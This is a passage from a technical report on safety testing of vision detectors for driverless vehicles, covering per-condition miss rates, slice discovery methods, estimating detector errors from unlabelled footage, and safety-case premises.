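Developers can also pool information between cells. Suppose a detector misses 4 of 10 buses on rainy nights, while similar cells have an average miss rate of 20%. If the developers give that average the weight of 20 extra buses, the pooled estimate is (4 + 0.20 × 20) / 30, or 27%. They can also set the weight with a statistical model that estimates how much the cells differ. Pooled estimates are usually more accurate on average, especially for cells with few examples.

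However, pooling assumes that similar cells behave similarly, and a table of combinations is partly meant to find the exceptions. In the previous section, for example, recall for night-time crowds was far below what the separate effects of darkness and crowding predicted. A model that pools information between cells could hide such a failure if it has few examples from that cell. Pooling is therefore more useful for deciding where to collect more data than for declaring an almost empty cell safe.

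### Setting limits by the harm of a miss

Using a single limit for all cells means treating every miss as equally serious. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse for a self-driving car than missing a parked car at the roadside, but it hardly matters for a system that counts vehicles. Suppose developers require a miss rate below 1% for pedestrians but accept 3% for cars and buses. If the test allows no misses, each of the 12 situations needs 300 pedestrians, 100 cars and 100 buses. The total falls from 10,800 objects to 6,000, of which 3,600 are pedestrians, the class most easily injured.

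The limit should also define a miss by the harm it could cause. A pedestrian is rarely in danger if the detector misses them in one frame and finds them a tenth of a second later, but they are in danger if it doesn't find them until the car can no longer stop. Developers can therefore count encounters and check whether the detector found each person in time. Counting each person once per encounter also removes the problem of repeated frames.

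The expected harm in a cell is the number of encounters times the miss rate times the average harm of a miss. If a shuttle passes 1,000 pedestrians a day in dry daylight and 5 on foggy nights, a 1% miss rate in both cells means ten misses a day in dry daylight and one every 20 days on foggy nights. If developers only wanted to reduce total harm, they could justify a much looser limit for foggy nights, which would also take less testing to verify. But people who regularly walk to work on foggy nights would then bear a much higher risk at each encounter. Developers can prevent this by combining a limit on total expected harm with a maximum miss rate for every cell.

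## Searching test data for weaknesses nobody listed

A table of classes and conditions can reveal failures only in the conditions its developers listed. Suppose they list light, weather and crowding, and their detector passes in every cell but misses most people pushing bicycles. These people are spread over many cells, so they barely raise the miss rate in any of them. Slice discovery methods search labelled test data for such groups. A slice is a subset whose members share a describable property, and the methods look for slices with error rates well above the average.

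### Why collecting the errors explains nothing

A useful slice of the test data needs a membership rule that does not depend on whether the detector failed, so that developers can apply the rule to new images. Otherwise, the subset with the highest error rate is simply the set of all errors, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, and developers would learn nothing new from it.

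Looking for common features among the errors can mislead, because a feature may be just as common among the correct detections. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians, and 60 of those it misses wear dark coats. If 240 of the 800 pedestrians it finds also wear dark coats, the miss rate for dark coats is 60 / 300, or 20%, the same as for all pedestrians.

### Ways to search

The oldest approach for images is to group them by similarity. An image encoder, often the one in CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) link each image to those with the most similar lists. Their search then selects at most a fixed share of the images, maximising their total loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) plus a bonus for every link between two selected images. Without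 the bonus, the search would select the images with the highest loss, whether or not they were similar.

For a YOLOv7 detector on BDD100K, the method found one slice where AP for pedestrians was 53.8, compared with 71.4 overall, and another where AP for traffic lights was 57.3, compared with 69.2 overall. The sample images from both slices all showed night scenes, while the images with the highest loss had hardly any visible pattern in common. Part of the gap in AP may come from a different number of objects per image at night.

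Someone still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to describe groups from two such algorithms and from a naive baseline. The participants found the algorithms' groups easier to describe, but only 70 of their 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Automatic descriptions can be just as unhelpful. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried *Domino* (2022), a clustering method, on a classifier that often failed to recognise celebrities in hats as people. The worst group contained 64% of the errors, but one of its descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person", which doesn't mention hats.

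In another approach, developers first label every object with attributes, such as clothing colour or time of day, then calculate the error rate for each attribute and combination. The results are easy to read, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single values, 144 pairs and 672 triples.

Some of these slices will look bad by chance, as in a large table of conditions. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that small samples make this worse, and compares statistical corrections. The slices also overlap, since "night" includes everyone in "night, dark clothing", so the tests are not independent. *FreaAI* (2021) therefore treats a low p-value as only a first sanity check. It also notes that ranking slices by p-value favours large ones, even over smaller slices with slightly higher error rates.

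A newer approach has a language model propose possible failures in ordinary sentences, then tests each one on the data. A sentence can describe a relation such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person", which is hard to express as a combination of separate attributes.

### Labelling pedestrians with CLIP

Gannamaneni and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, developed a version of the attribute approach for safety testing. Experts choose the attributes in advance, ideally from the system's declared operating conditions. The method then works as follows:

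1. Crop each labelled pedestrian from the image and discard the smallest ones, whose attributes are hard to see.
2. Have CLIP choose between descriptions of each crop, such as bright or dark clothing.
3. Record whether the model under test found the pedestrian.
4. Run SliceLine, a search algorithm for tables of data, on the attributes and errors.

SliceLine ranks slices by a score that balances severity against size. With the settings in the paper, it is:

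score = 0.95 × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − 0.05 × (objects outside the slice / objects inside it)

Suppose the overall miss rate is 20%. A slice with a miss rate of 50% that covers 5% of the objects scores 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 19, or 0.48. A slice with a miss rate of 35% that covers 25% of the objects scores 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.56, so it ranks higher despite its lower miss rate. The search considered combinations of at most two attributes.

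The method searches only for misses. Almost any object can cause a false alarm, so explaining false alarms would require attributes for almost anything that might appear in a street.

### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP mislabels some pedestrians, especially those who are blurred or partly hidden. These errors mix pedestrians who have an attribute with those who don't, which makes a weakness look milder than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by having people check 60 image crops per attribute to estimate how often CLIP's labels are right.

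Suppose 80% of the images that CLIP tags "night" really show night, and so do 5% of the others. The detector's error rate is 0.44 on the tagged images and 0.215 on the rest. If *N* is the true error rate at night and *D* the true rate by day, then:

0.80 *N* + 0.20 *D* = 0.44

0.05 *N* + 0.95 *D* = 0.215

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = (0.95 × 0.44 − 0.20 × 0.215) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.50

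The true error rate at night is therefore 0.50, and the rate by day is 0.20.

The equations assume that the detector's errors are independent of CLIP's, so that the detector fails equally often on night images whether CLIP tags them correctly or not, and likewise for day images. This assumption is wrong if the same feature causes errors in both models. Suppose the day images that CLIP tags as night show dark underpasses, where the detector also has an error rate of 0.50. The observed error rate on images tagged as night is then 0.50, which is the true night rate, but the correction raises it to 0.58. The full formula has extra terms for this dependence, but estimating them takes a lot of manual labelling, so Gannamaneni and colleagues leave them out of the search.

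When tags are barely more accurate than guesses, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the observed rates become large errors in the result. The method discards slices where this effect is extreme.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on the celebrity photographs, which have human-made attribute labels. The classifier recognised 94% of the 202,599 faces as people. The seven highest-ranked slices all involved hats, and the table shows the error rates for four of them.

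| Slice | With CLIP's labels | Corrected | With human-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Error rates based on CLIP's labels were too low for all seven weak slices, and the corrected rates were too high for six of them. The corrected rate was closer to the true one for five slices, equally far off for one and further off for one. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating errors is safer than underestimating them. The corrected rates are thus useful for deciding which slices to examine, but too rough to treat as measured error rates.

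### Weaknesses in driving and railway models

The same method produced the following results for pedestrians in three existing models. The first is a public detector. The other two outline objects pixel by pixel; the second is public, and an industrial partner trained the third.

| Model | Test images | Overall miss rate | Worst slice found | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 0.06 | partly hidden, not blurry | 0.22 |
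| SETR | Cityscapes | 0.01 | adult, darker skin | 0.10 |
| Panoptic-FCN | RailSem19 (railways) | 0.64 | young, darker skin | 1.00 |

These results are leads to follow up, and some are doubtful. All five of the worst slices for Faster R-CNN included the label "not blurry", although a sharp image should make a pedestrian easier to find. This label was right for 48% of the checked crops and "blurry" for 71%, so the denominator in the correction is 0.19 (0.48 + 0.71 − 1). An error of one percentage point in the observed miss rate for "not blurry" pedestrians therefore changes the corrected rate by almost four points. With only 60 checked crops per label, the true denominator could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36.

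The railway model's corrected miss rate is capped at 1.00, but the paper's figures imply an uncapped value of 1.10. A miss rate cannot exceed 1.00, so at least one input or assumption must be wrong.

The finding about skin colour in Cityscapes matters for fairness and deserves a proper test, but the evidence for it is weak. CLIP's label for darker skin was right for only 55% of the checked crops. If CLIP tends to apply that label to people in shadow, and SETR tends to miss people in shadow, the independence assumption fails and an effect of light is mistaken for an effect of skin colour. Gannamaneni and colleagues also included training images from Cityscapes and RailSem19 in the search, and models usually make fewer errors on images they were trained on.

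### Testing proposed failures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2025) use the hypothesis approach in *GH-ESD*. They give a language model a description of the detector's task, and it lists reasons the detector might fail, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. To find patterns specific to the data, they also use a vision-language model to describe regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.

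The vision-language model then scores how well each object or false alarm fits each hypothesis. It receives the box and the hypothesis and must answer yes or no. The matching score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, Zhang and colleagues expect errors to become more frequent as the matching score rises. They keep the objects that score above 0.5, sort them by score and move a window along the list. In each window with at least five objects, they fit a straight line to the errors. They accept the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

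The benchmark for testing the method uses more than 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three experienced researchers defined 21 weaknesses from the pooled errors of four detectors, such as missing closed umbrellas and mistaking red traffic signs for stop signs. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these weaknesses and to 21 similar ones for segmentation.

The main measure is the share of the ten best-matching objects in a discovered slice that belong to the expert-defined slice. Averaged over the 21 detection slices, this share was 0.73 for GH-ESD and 0.63 for HiBug2, an attribute-based method. For the top five objects, the shares were nearly equal, at 0.78 for GH-ESD and up to 0.77 for HiBug2. For the top 20, they were 0.66 and 0.53. GH-ESD did better on misses (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64).

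A match can score highly even when its description is wrong. For the expert slice of missed people inside cars, GH-ESD's best match was described as "out of focus person", although nine of the match's top ten objects belonged to the expert slice. A developer who trusted this description would collect blurry photographs instead of photographs of people behind windscreens.

Zhang and colleagues also checked each method's descriptions against weaknesses defined by experts. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% matched one of these weaknesses, and together they covered 90% of the experts' list. HiBug2 produced 3,666 attribute combinations, of which 36% matched, and these covered 71% of the list. The language model that judged the matches was the same one GH-ESD used to write its hypotheses, which may have favoured GH-ESD.

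### How easily chance produces a trend

Taking the steepest of many windows favours chance findings, because random errors will form a rising pattern somewhere in a long list. Suppose a hypothesis is irrelevant and the detector misses 20% of objects whatever their matching score. In a window of five objects with evenly spaced scores, the slope exceeds 0.2 about 27% of the time. With ten separate windows, at least one slope exceeds 0.2 96% of the time. Even in a window of 100 objects, with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the slope exceeds 0.2 about 24% of the time.

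Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between matching scores and errors. Its F1 for separating real weaknesses from false ones was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the steepest slope, and the result remained stable after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. This suggests that chance findings had little effect on the benchmark results.

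However, the benchmark is poorly suited to revealing chance trends. To keep the evaluation clean, Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the expert-defined slices with the correct answer, which left few errors that could make an irrelevant hypothesis look true by chance. Ordinary test data contains many unexplained errors, so the stricter test is safer there.

The trend test can also reject a real weakness. If a detector misses 60% of closed umbrellas, whether they match the description well or only fairly well, the trend is flat even though the miss rate is high. Comparing the slice's miss rate with the overall rate would catch this case.

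Zhang and colleagues used one of the weaknesses they found, bicycles partly hidden by people, to improve a detector. Ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images raised its AP for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to groups with high errors, including those linked to this weakness, raised it to 33.6 instead. The weighted version also used a learning rate five times as high, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from knowing the weakness.

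### Expert questions and the model's own concepts

*VISLIX*, by Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), lets experts take part in the search. It clusters a detector's misses and false alarms by the content of each box and its immediate surroundings, and language models write an explanation for each cluster. Experts can then edit the clusters or type in a weakness they suspect. Six experts who tried it on four detectors found, for example, that one detector often made errors on cars at airports and that some apparent errors were labelling mistakes.

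One expert suspected that snow caused problems and searched for cars in snow. The slice had five false alarms, eight misses and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. The 95% interval for that recall is about 0.10 to 0.57. The search also starts from errors and adds correct detections only if they look similar enough, so it may leave out cars in snow that the detector found. This can make recall look too low, which is a milder form of the problem with collecting errors.

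The written explanations were sometimes wrong. For one group of errors, the explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had boxed only part of the dog or that these objects hid part of it.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanations more directly on the model. The method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use only these to choose a class. Changing one predicted concept shows how much it affects the result. One model mistook a group of land birds for waterbirds, and a main cause was that it wrongly judged them to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds.

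The method can also distinguish a wrongly predicted concept from a rare combination of correctly predicted ones. These two problems call for different training data. But the method requires concept labels and this special type of model, and Konforti and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. It therefore cannot explain the errors of an ordinary detector that a developer already has.

### Missing conditions and exaggerated slices

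A search cannot find a weakness in a condition that is missing from the test data. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that uneven coverage limits these methods in general. A language model may propose "pedestrians in snow" as a weakness, but developers cannot test this without snowy images. They can still use such a hypothesis to decide what data to collect.

A slice also tends to look worse than it really is in the data used to find it. Suppose a search compares 100 separate slices of 50 objects each, all with a true miss rate of 20%. The worst slice will have a miss rate of about 35% on average, just by chance. On new images, its miss rate will average 20% again. A slice with a real weakness will usually have a lower miss rate on new images too, but it will still be above the overall average.

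Developers can avoid this by setting aside some of the data, preferably whole drives, before the search begins. They search the rest, write down the membership rule for each suspicious slice, and apply it unchanged to the data they set aside. If the set-aside data contains too few matching objects for a useful confidence interval, they need to collect more. A high miss rate on the fresh data confirms the weakness, but finding its cause may still take a controlled test. Developers can add the confirmed slice to their table of conditions and test every later version of the detector on it.

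## Estimating errors at a new site from unlabelled footage

The tests described so far need labelled images, which a new site usually lacks. Unlabelled footage is much easier to get. A shuttle operator can drive a camera along a planned route for a week before launch, but annotators may need months to draw a box around every pedestrian in that footage. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's errors from its outputs on unlabelled data, usually also using labelled data from elsewhere.

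### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a detector draws 100 pedestrian boxes at each of two sites, with the same scores. The first site has 100 pedestrians, and every box is correct. The second has 200 pedestrians, and the detector misses the 100 who wear dark clothing. Recall is 1.00 at the first site and 0.50 at the second, but any method that uses only the detector's outputs must give the same estimate for both.

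Looking at the images doesn't always reveal errors, because a camera may record the same black pixels for an empty verge and for a person in dark clothing. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the general point that no one can work out a classifier's accuracy on new images without assuming some limit on how the link between images and labels may change. This holds even with full knowledge of the labelled data and the new images.

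### Recovering class frequencies

One possible restriction is label shift, in which only the class frequencies change. The confusion rates from the labelled data then still apply at the new site, and Lipton and colleagues use them to work out how common each class is there. Suppose a model calls 80% of trucks and 10% of buses trucks, and the site has no other vehicles. The model calls 24% of the vehicles there trucks. If *t* is the true share of trucks, then:

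0.80 *t* + 0.10 (1 − *t*) = 0.24

*t* = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The true share of trucks is 20%. Of the 24% that the model classifies as trucks, 16 percentage points are real trucks, so truck precision is 0.67. On labelled data with equal numbers of trucks and buses, it would have been 0.89. The method assumes the recall of 0.80 rather than estimating it.

With more classes, there is one such equation per class. Lipton and colleagues also require the model's outputs to differ enough between classes. If the model labelled 30% of trucks and 20% of buses as trucks, the divisor would be 0.10 instead of 0.70, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share would change the estimate by ten points instead of 1.4. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns of this amplification. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes alternatives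 that use the model's scores instead of its final labels.

Now suppose that 20% of vehicles are still trucks, but darkness lowers the share of trucks that the model recognises from 80% to 50%. The model then calls 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 18%, of the vehicles trucks. With the old rates, the formula gives 0.08 / 0.70, or 11%, about half the true share. Nothing in the output reveals the mistake, because a well-lit site with 11% trucks would also produce 18%. A negative estimate would prove that an assumption is wrong, but the assumptions can be wrong even when the estimate is plausible. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows a few features to change along with the class frequencies, but still requires everything else to stay the same.

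Detectors add another difficulty because they can miss objects entirely. Suppose a detector labels 80% of trucks as trucks and 5% as buses, labels 75% of buses as buses and 10% as trucks, and misses the remaining 15% of each class. If it draws 240 truck boxes and 610 bus boxes in 1,000 images, solving the two equations for the true counts gives 200 trucks and 800 buses. If fog halves the number of boxes in both classes, the estimate falls to 100 trucks and 400 buses, the same as on a clear day with half the traffic. False alarms on background cause the opposite error. If new scenery triggers 60 extra truck boxes, the equations overestimate the number of trucks by about 76.

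### Estimates from confidence scores

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 80% of detections with scores near 0.80 are right. If it is calibrated at the new site, the average score of its truck boxes is an estimate of its truck precision.

Recall is the hardest error rate to estimate this way. A classifier gives every image a score for every class, so a truck that it calls a bus still has a truck score, and adding up the truck scores gives an estimate of the number of trucks. A detector scores only the boxes it forms, so the estimate leaves out any object without a box. Suppose a detector keeps 300 pedestrian boxes with an average score of 0.80 and discards 400 others, none of them duplicates, with an average of 0.10. If the scores are calibrated, it has found 240 pedestrians and discarded 40, which gives an estimated recall of 240 / 280, or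 0.86. But if another 100 pedestrians have no box, the true recall is 240 / 380, or 0.63. A detector can be well calibrated and still miss objects in this way, as the night test by Mahin and colleagues showed.

Scores calibrated on labelled data may also be too high at a new site. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes average thresholded confidence, which does not treat scores as probabilities. Suppose a classifier is correct on 90% of the labelled images, and 90% of all the labelled images score above 0.62. If only 75% of the new images score above 0.62, the method estimates an accuracy of 75%. It still assumes that the relation between scores and errors stays the same.

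### Reweighting labelled data

Another approach gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new footage. In the earlier example of two sites, reweighting site A's results to match site B's share of night-time pedestrians gives a predicted recall of 0.62 at site B. The actual recall is 0.56, because the detector also does worse at site B within each condition.

Reweighting assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate on similar images from the labelled site and the new one. It cannot estimate errors in conditions that the labelled data lack, such as snow. The weights can also be wrong. Unlabelled footage shows how many images were taken at night, but the share of pedestrians who appear at night must be estimated, and counting detections will understate it if the detector misses more pedestrians in the dark.

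### Calibrating each class separately

A single correction to the scores of all classes can miss errors that cancel out between classes. Suppose half of a model's predictions are "truck", with an average score of 0.90, half are "bus", with an average score of 0.70, and 80% of each are correct. The overall average score and the overall accuracy are both 0.80, so a single correction changes nothing. At a site where nearly all predictions are "truck", estimating accuracy from the average score would give about 0.90 instead of 0.80.

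*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each class. On labelled validation data, it adjusts the scores of each predicted class until their average matches the share of that class's predictions that are correct. The full version averages the estimates from three methods.

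MOVAL was tested on three classification tasks and three segmentation tasks. Two of the classification tasks used artificially corrupted images of everyday objects, and the models had trained on up to 100 times as many images of common classes as of rare ones. The third used skin lesions, with training images from one collection and test images from seven others. The segmentation tasks used MRI scans of the heart, prostate and brain, and the test scans came from other hospitals or scanners or were artificially distorted. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. Recall, precision and F1 are per-class measures.

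| Estimated measure | Classification, best earlier method | Classification, MOVAL | 2D scans, best earlier method | 2D scans, MOVAL | 3D scans, best earlier method | 3D scans, MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 7.7 |

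MOVAL estimated overall classification accuracy to within about 3 points on average, but its recall estimates for individual classes were off by 16. A class with an estimated recall of 0.80 could easily have a true recall of 0.64. On the task with ten kinds of object, the recall error was 9.5 points. The precision estimates were the least accurate, and Li and colleagues advise confirming them with a labelled sample if a class is very rare or the class mix has changed. They also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure. This may make the results look better than a user would get, because a user without labels cannot know which combination will work best.

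Calibrating by class helped only partly when the class mix changed. In a test with only the two rarest classes, it reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Li and colleagues state that performance is not identifiable from unlabelled data in general, and they recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe. They suggest checking whether different confidence measures give very different estimates, which would be a warning sign.

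None of the six tasks involves drawing boxes. In segmentation, every pixel has a score, so even a lesion the model misses can affect the estimate. MOVAL's recall results may therefore overstate how well such a method could work for detectors.

### A radar test with a fixed class mix

Low confidence is a poor sign of error if a model makes its mistakes confidently. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model's outputs with the class mix in its training data. Its method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), pairs each output with a label so that the labels have the same class mix as the training data and the total mismatch between outputs and labels is as small as possible. The average mismatch is the estimated error rate.

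Suppose half of the training examples contained a target. At the new site, the model reports a target in only two of ten radar cells, with complete confidence in all ten answers. Its average confidence implies an error rate of zero. POT assumes that half of the cells still contain targets, which would make at least three answers wrong, so it estimates an error rate of 30%. But if there are fewer ships at the new site and only two cells contain targets, the model may have made no errors.

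Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over three days as the waves changed. They trained eight models, each on one recording, and tested each model on the other 70. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and actual error rates, in percentage points. This average weights mild and severe failures equally.

| Method | Target or no target | Four target types or no target |
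|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by score | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| POT with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods underestimated errors most when the model was doing worst, which is when a warning matters most. However, the conditions favoured POT, which assumes that the class mix stays fixed but allows appearance to change. The radar covered the same area throughout, including the same two buoys, so the class mix probably changed little. Lipton and colleagues' method instead assumes that appearance stays fixed and allows the class mix to change. A move to a new site often changes both the class mix and appearance.

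### Lane detection on unfamiliar roads

Confidence did better in a study of lane markings. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) trained a lane detector on residential roads and tested it in four other kinds of place. They did the same for weather, training on clear conditions, and for time of day, training on daytime footage. They estimated the detector's F1 on each clip of about 200 frames without using labels from the new conditions.

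Their method combines features of the detected lanes with general image features from CLIP. The image features help when the detector reports no lanes, either because there are none or because it missed them all. The average-confidence method has no scores to average in that case, so Wu and colleagues set its estimate to zero.

Over the ten new conditions, LanePerf's F1 estimates were off by 0.117 on average, compared with 0.130 for average confidence. Their rank correlation with true F1 was 0.727, compared with 0.669. Both methods did worst in parking lots, with errors of 0.188 and 0.195, but average confidence did better than LanePerf at night and on highways. The three methods designed to correct or replace raw confidence scores all had larger average errors than the raw scores. Wu and colleagues attribute this to fitting the methods too closely to the original conditions.

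These errors are large compared with the changes the method should reveal. The detector's F1 fell by 0.14, from 0.61 in clear weather to 0.47 in rain, and LanePerf's average error on rainy clips was 0.117. Estimates for single clips are therefore more useful for choosing which clips to inspect than for deciding whether the detector meets a limit.

### From short windows of video to whole datasets

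Similar work on object detectors began with monitoring during use. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a monitoring network that used a detector's internal features over ten consecutive frames to predict which of five ranges the detector's mAP fell into. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted mAP was below 0.4. They trained the detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third.

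At a setting that gave false alarms in 5% of good windows, the monitor caught 88% to 95% of bad ones. Some of the paper's summary scores are too low to be consistent with these rates, so the exact figures are uncertain. With one window per second, this false alarm rate could mean up to 180 false alarms an hour.

The monitor also relies on mAP, which averages AP across classes and can hide a failure in one of them. The detectors had two classes, vehicles and pedestrians. A window with an AP of 0.80 for vehicles and 0.05 for pedestrians has an mAP of 0.43 and triggers no alarm. *LFA* (2026), a successor, avoids this averaging by predicting whether a frame contains any missed object. However, it gives a frame with one missed car at the edge of the scene the same label as a frame with ten missed pedestrians.

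Other successors estimate mAP for a whole set of images. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) measures how much a detector's boxes change when some of its internal features are randomly switched off. It then uses hundreds of altered versions of labelled datasets to learn how this stability relates to mAP.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's mAP from the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes. If many of the deleted boxes around a confident detection also had high scores, the detection is probably correct. If a low-scoring detection lines up closely with even weaker boxes, the detector has probably made the same mistake repeatedly. Yoo and colleagues combined these two signals in a formula,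 fitted it on labelled datasets with artificial noise, blur, snow and fog, and then applied it to a dataset they had left out.

Each test covered a single class, so these are per-class estimates. On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical error was 4.6 points for cars and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.0 for the best earlier methods. The paper's text gives 5.0 for cars, but the values in its table average 4.6. The error grew with the severity of the artificial corruption. The method depends on its two signals relating to mAP at the new site as they do on the altered images. It is not directly suited to detectors that don't use suppression, such as RF-DETR, and it doesn't show how much of a low AP comes from missed objects.

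In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter each image in several ways and check whether the detector's boxes stay in the same places. They report over 90% agreement between this check and F1 and two other label-based measures. However, the check doesn't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every version of an image, because the boxes are still consistent.

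A second model could reveal some of these missed objects if it makes different mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), comparing the classifiers' predictions with a reference that included CLIP. Their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, barely better than the 6.7 points for the best method without an outside model. The gain could be larger for detectors, because a second detector can draw boxes where the first drew none, but the estimate would still omit people whom both miss.

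### Choosing which footage to label

Even a rough estimate can help developers decide what to label first. Suppose a method flags 10% of the clips from a new site as likely failures. Labelling only those clips would exaggerate the overall miss rate and leave out any failures in the other clips. Developers can instead label random samples of the flagged and unflagged clips, then weight the results by each group's share of the footage. If the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in the flagged clips and 15% in the others, and both groups average the same number of pedestrians per clip, the overall miss rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 17.5%.

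To measure recall, annotators must search whole images, ideally without seeing the detector's boxes, which could lead them to overlook the same objects the detector missed. In *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, Anirudh and Turaga (2014) reduced this work with pooled testing, a method from disease surveys that checks several samples together. Suppose annotators check image regions without boxes in groups of ten and find a missed object in 20 of 100 groups. If a share *m* of the regions contain a missed object, the chance that a group has none is (1 − *m*)¹⁰. Setting this to 0.80, the observed share of groups with none, gives an *m* of about 2.2%. Anirudh and Turaga found that people needed to check only 5% to 10% of the samples to estimate such proportions accurately.

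A modest labelled sample can also test a label-free estimate. Suppose a method estimates pedestrian recall at 0.80, and annotators label 200 randomly chosen pedestrians, each appearing once in the sample. If the detector found 130 of them, its recall is 0.65, with a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.71, and developers should reject the estimate. If it found 158, the interval is 0.73 to 0.84, which is consistent with the estimate for pedestrians overall at this site, but the estimate could still be wrong for children or for crowds at night.

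Labels can also correct an estimate. In the dark-site example, the model called 18% of vehicles trucks, and the old rates gave a truck share of 11%. If annotators label 100 trucks at the site and the model recognises 50 of them, the divisor becomes 0.50 − 0.10, and the estimate rises to 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%, which is the true share. With only 100 labelled trucks, the true recognition rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%, so the truck share could be from 16% to 27%. The estimate also assumes that the model still calls 10% of buses trucks in the dark, which developers can check by labelling some buses.

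## From test results to a decision to deploy

Suppose a company has tested its detector in every expected condition and wants to run driverless shuttles past a railway station. Its test results describe labelled images, but the decision concerns future traffic. Developers connect the two with a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the shuttle, the argument could have six premises:

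1. The declared operating conditions match the route.
2. The test images represent those conditions.
3. The labels on the test images are right.
4. The detector's error rate for each class is below its limit in each condition.
5. Meeting these limits keeps the risk of injury acceptably low.
6. The detector and the route stay as they were during testing.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the six premises independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A false premise removes part of the reason for believing that the shuttle is safe, though it doesn't prove that the shuttle is dangerous.

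### How the premises can fail

Weather records, traffic counts and a year of recordings can show that the declared conditions match the route, but they can miss rare events. A vehicle may also encounter conditions that its developer has excluded. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, gives the example of a vehicle that is not meant to drive in snow (UL, 2023). Its developer still has to argue that the vehicle can stop safely in unexpected snow, and that such snow is rare enough for the risk of these stops to be acceptable.

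If the test set's counts of objects by class and condition match those in recordings from the route, that supports the premise that the tests are representative. But a test set with matching counts can still be too easy if it shares streets or video sequences with the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which models that draw road maps from sensor data performed significantly worse when researchers tested them only in places absent from the training data.

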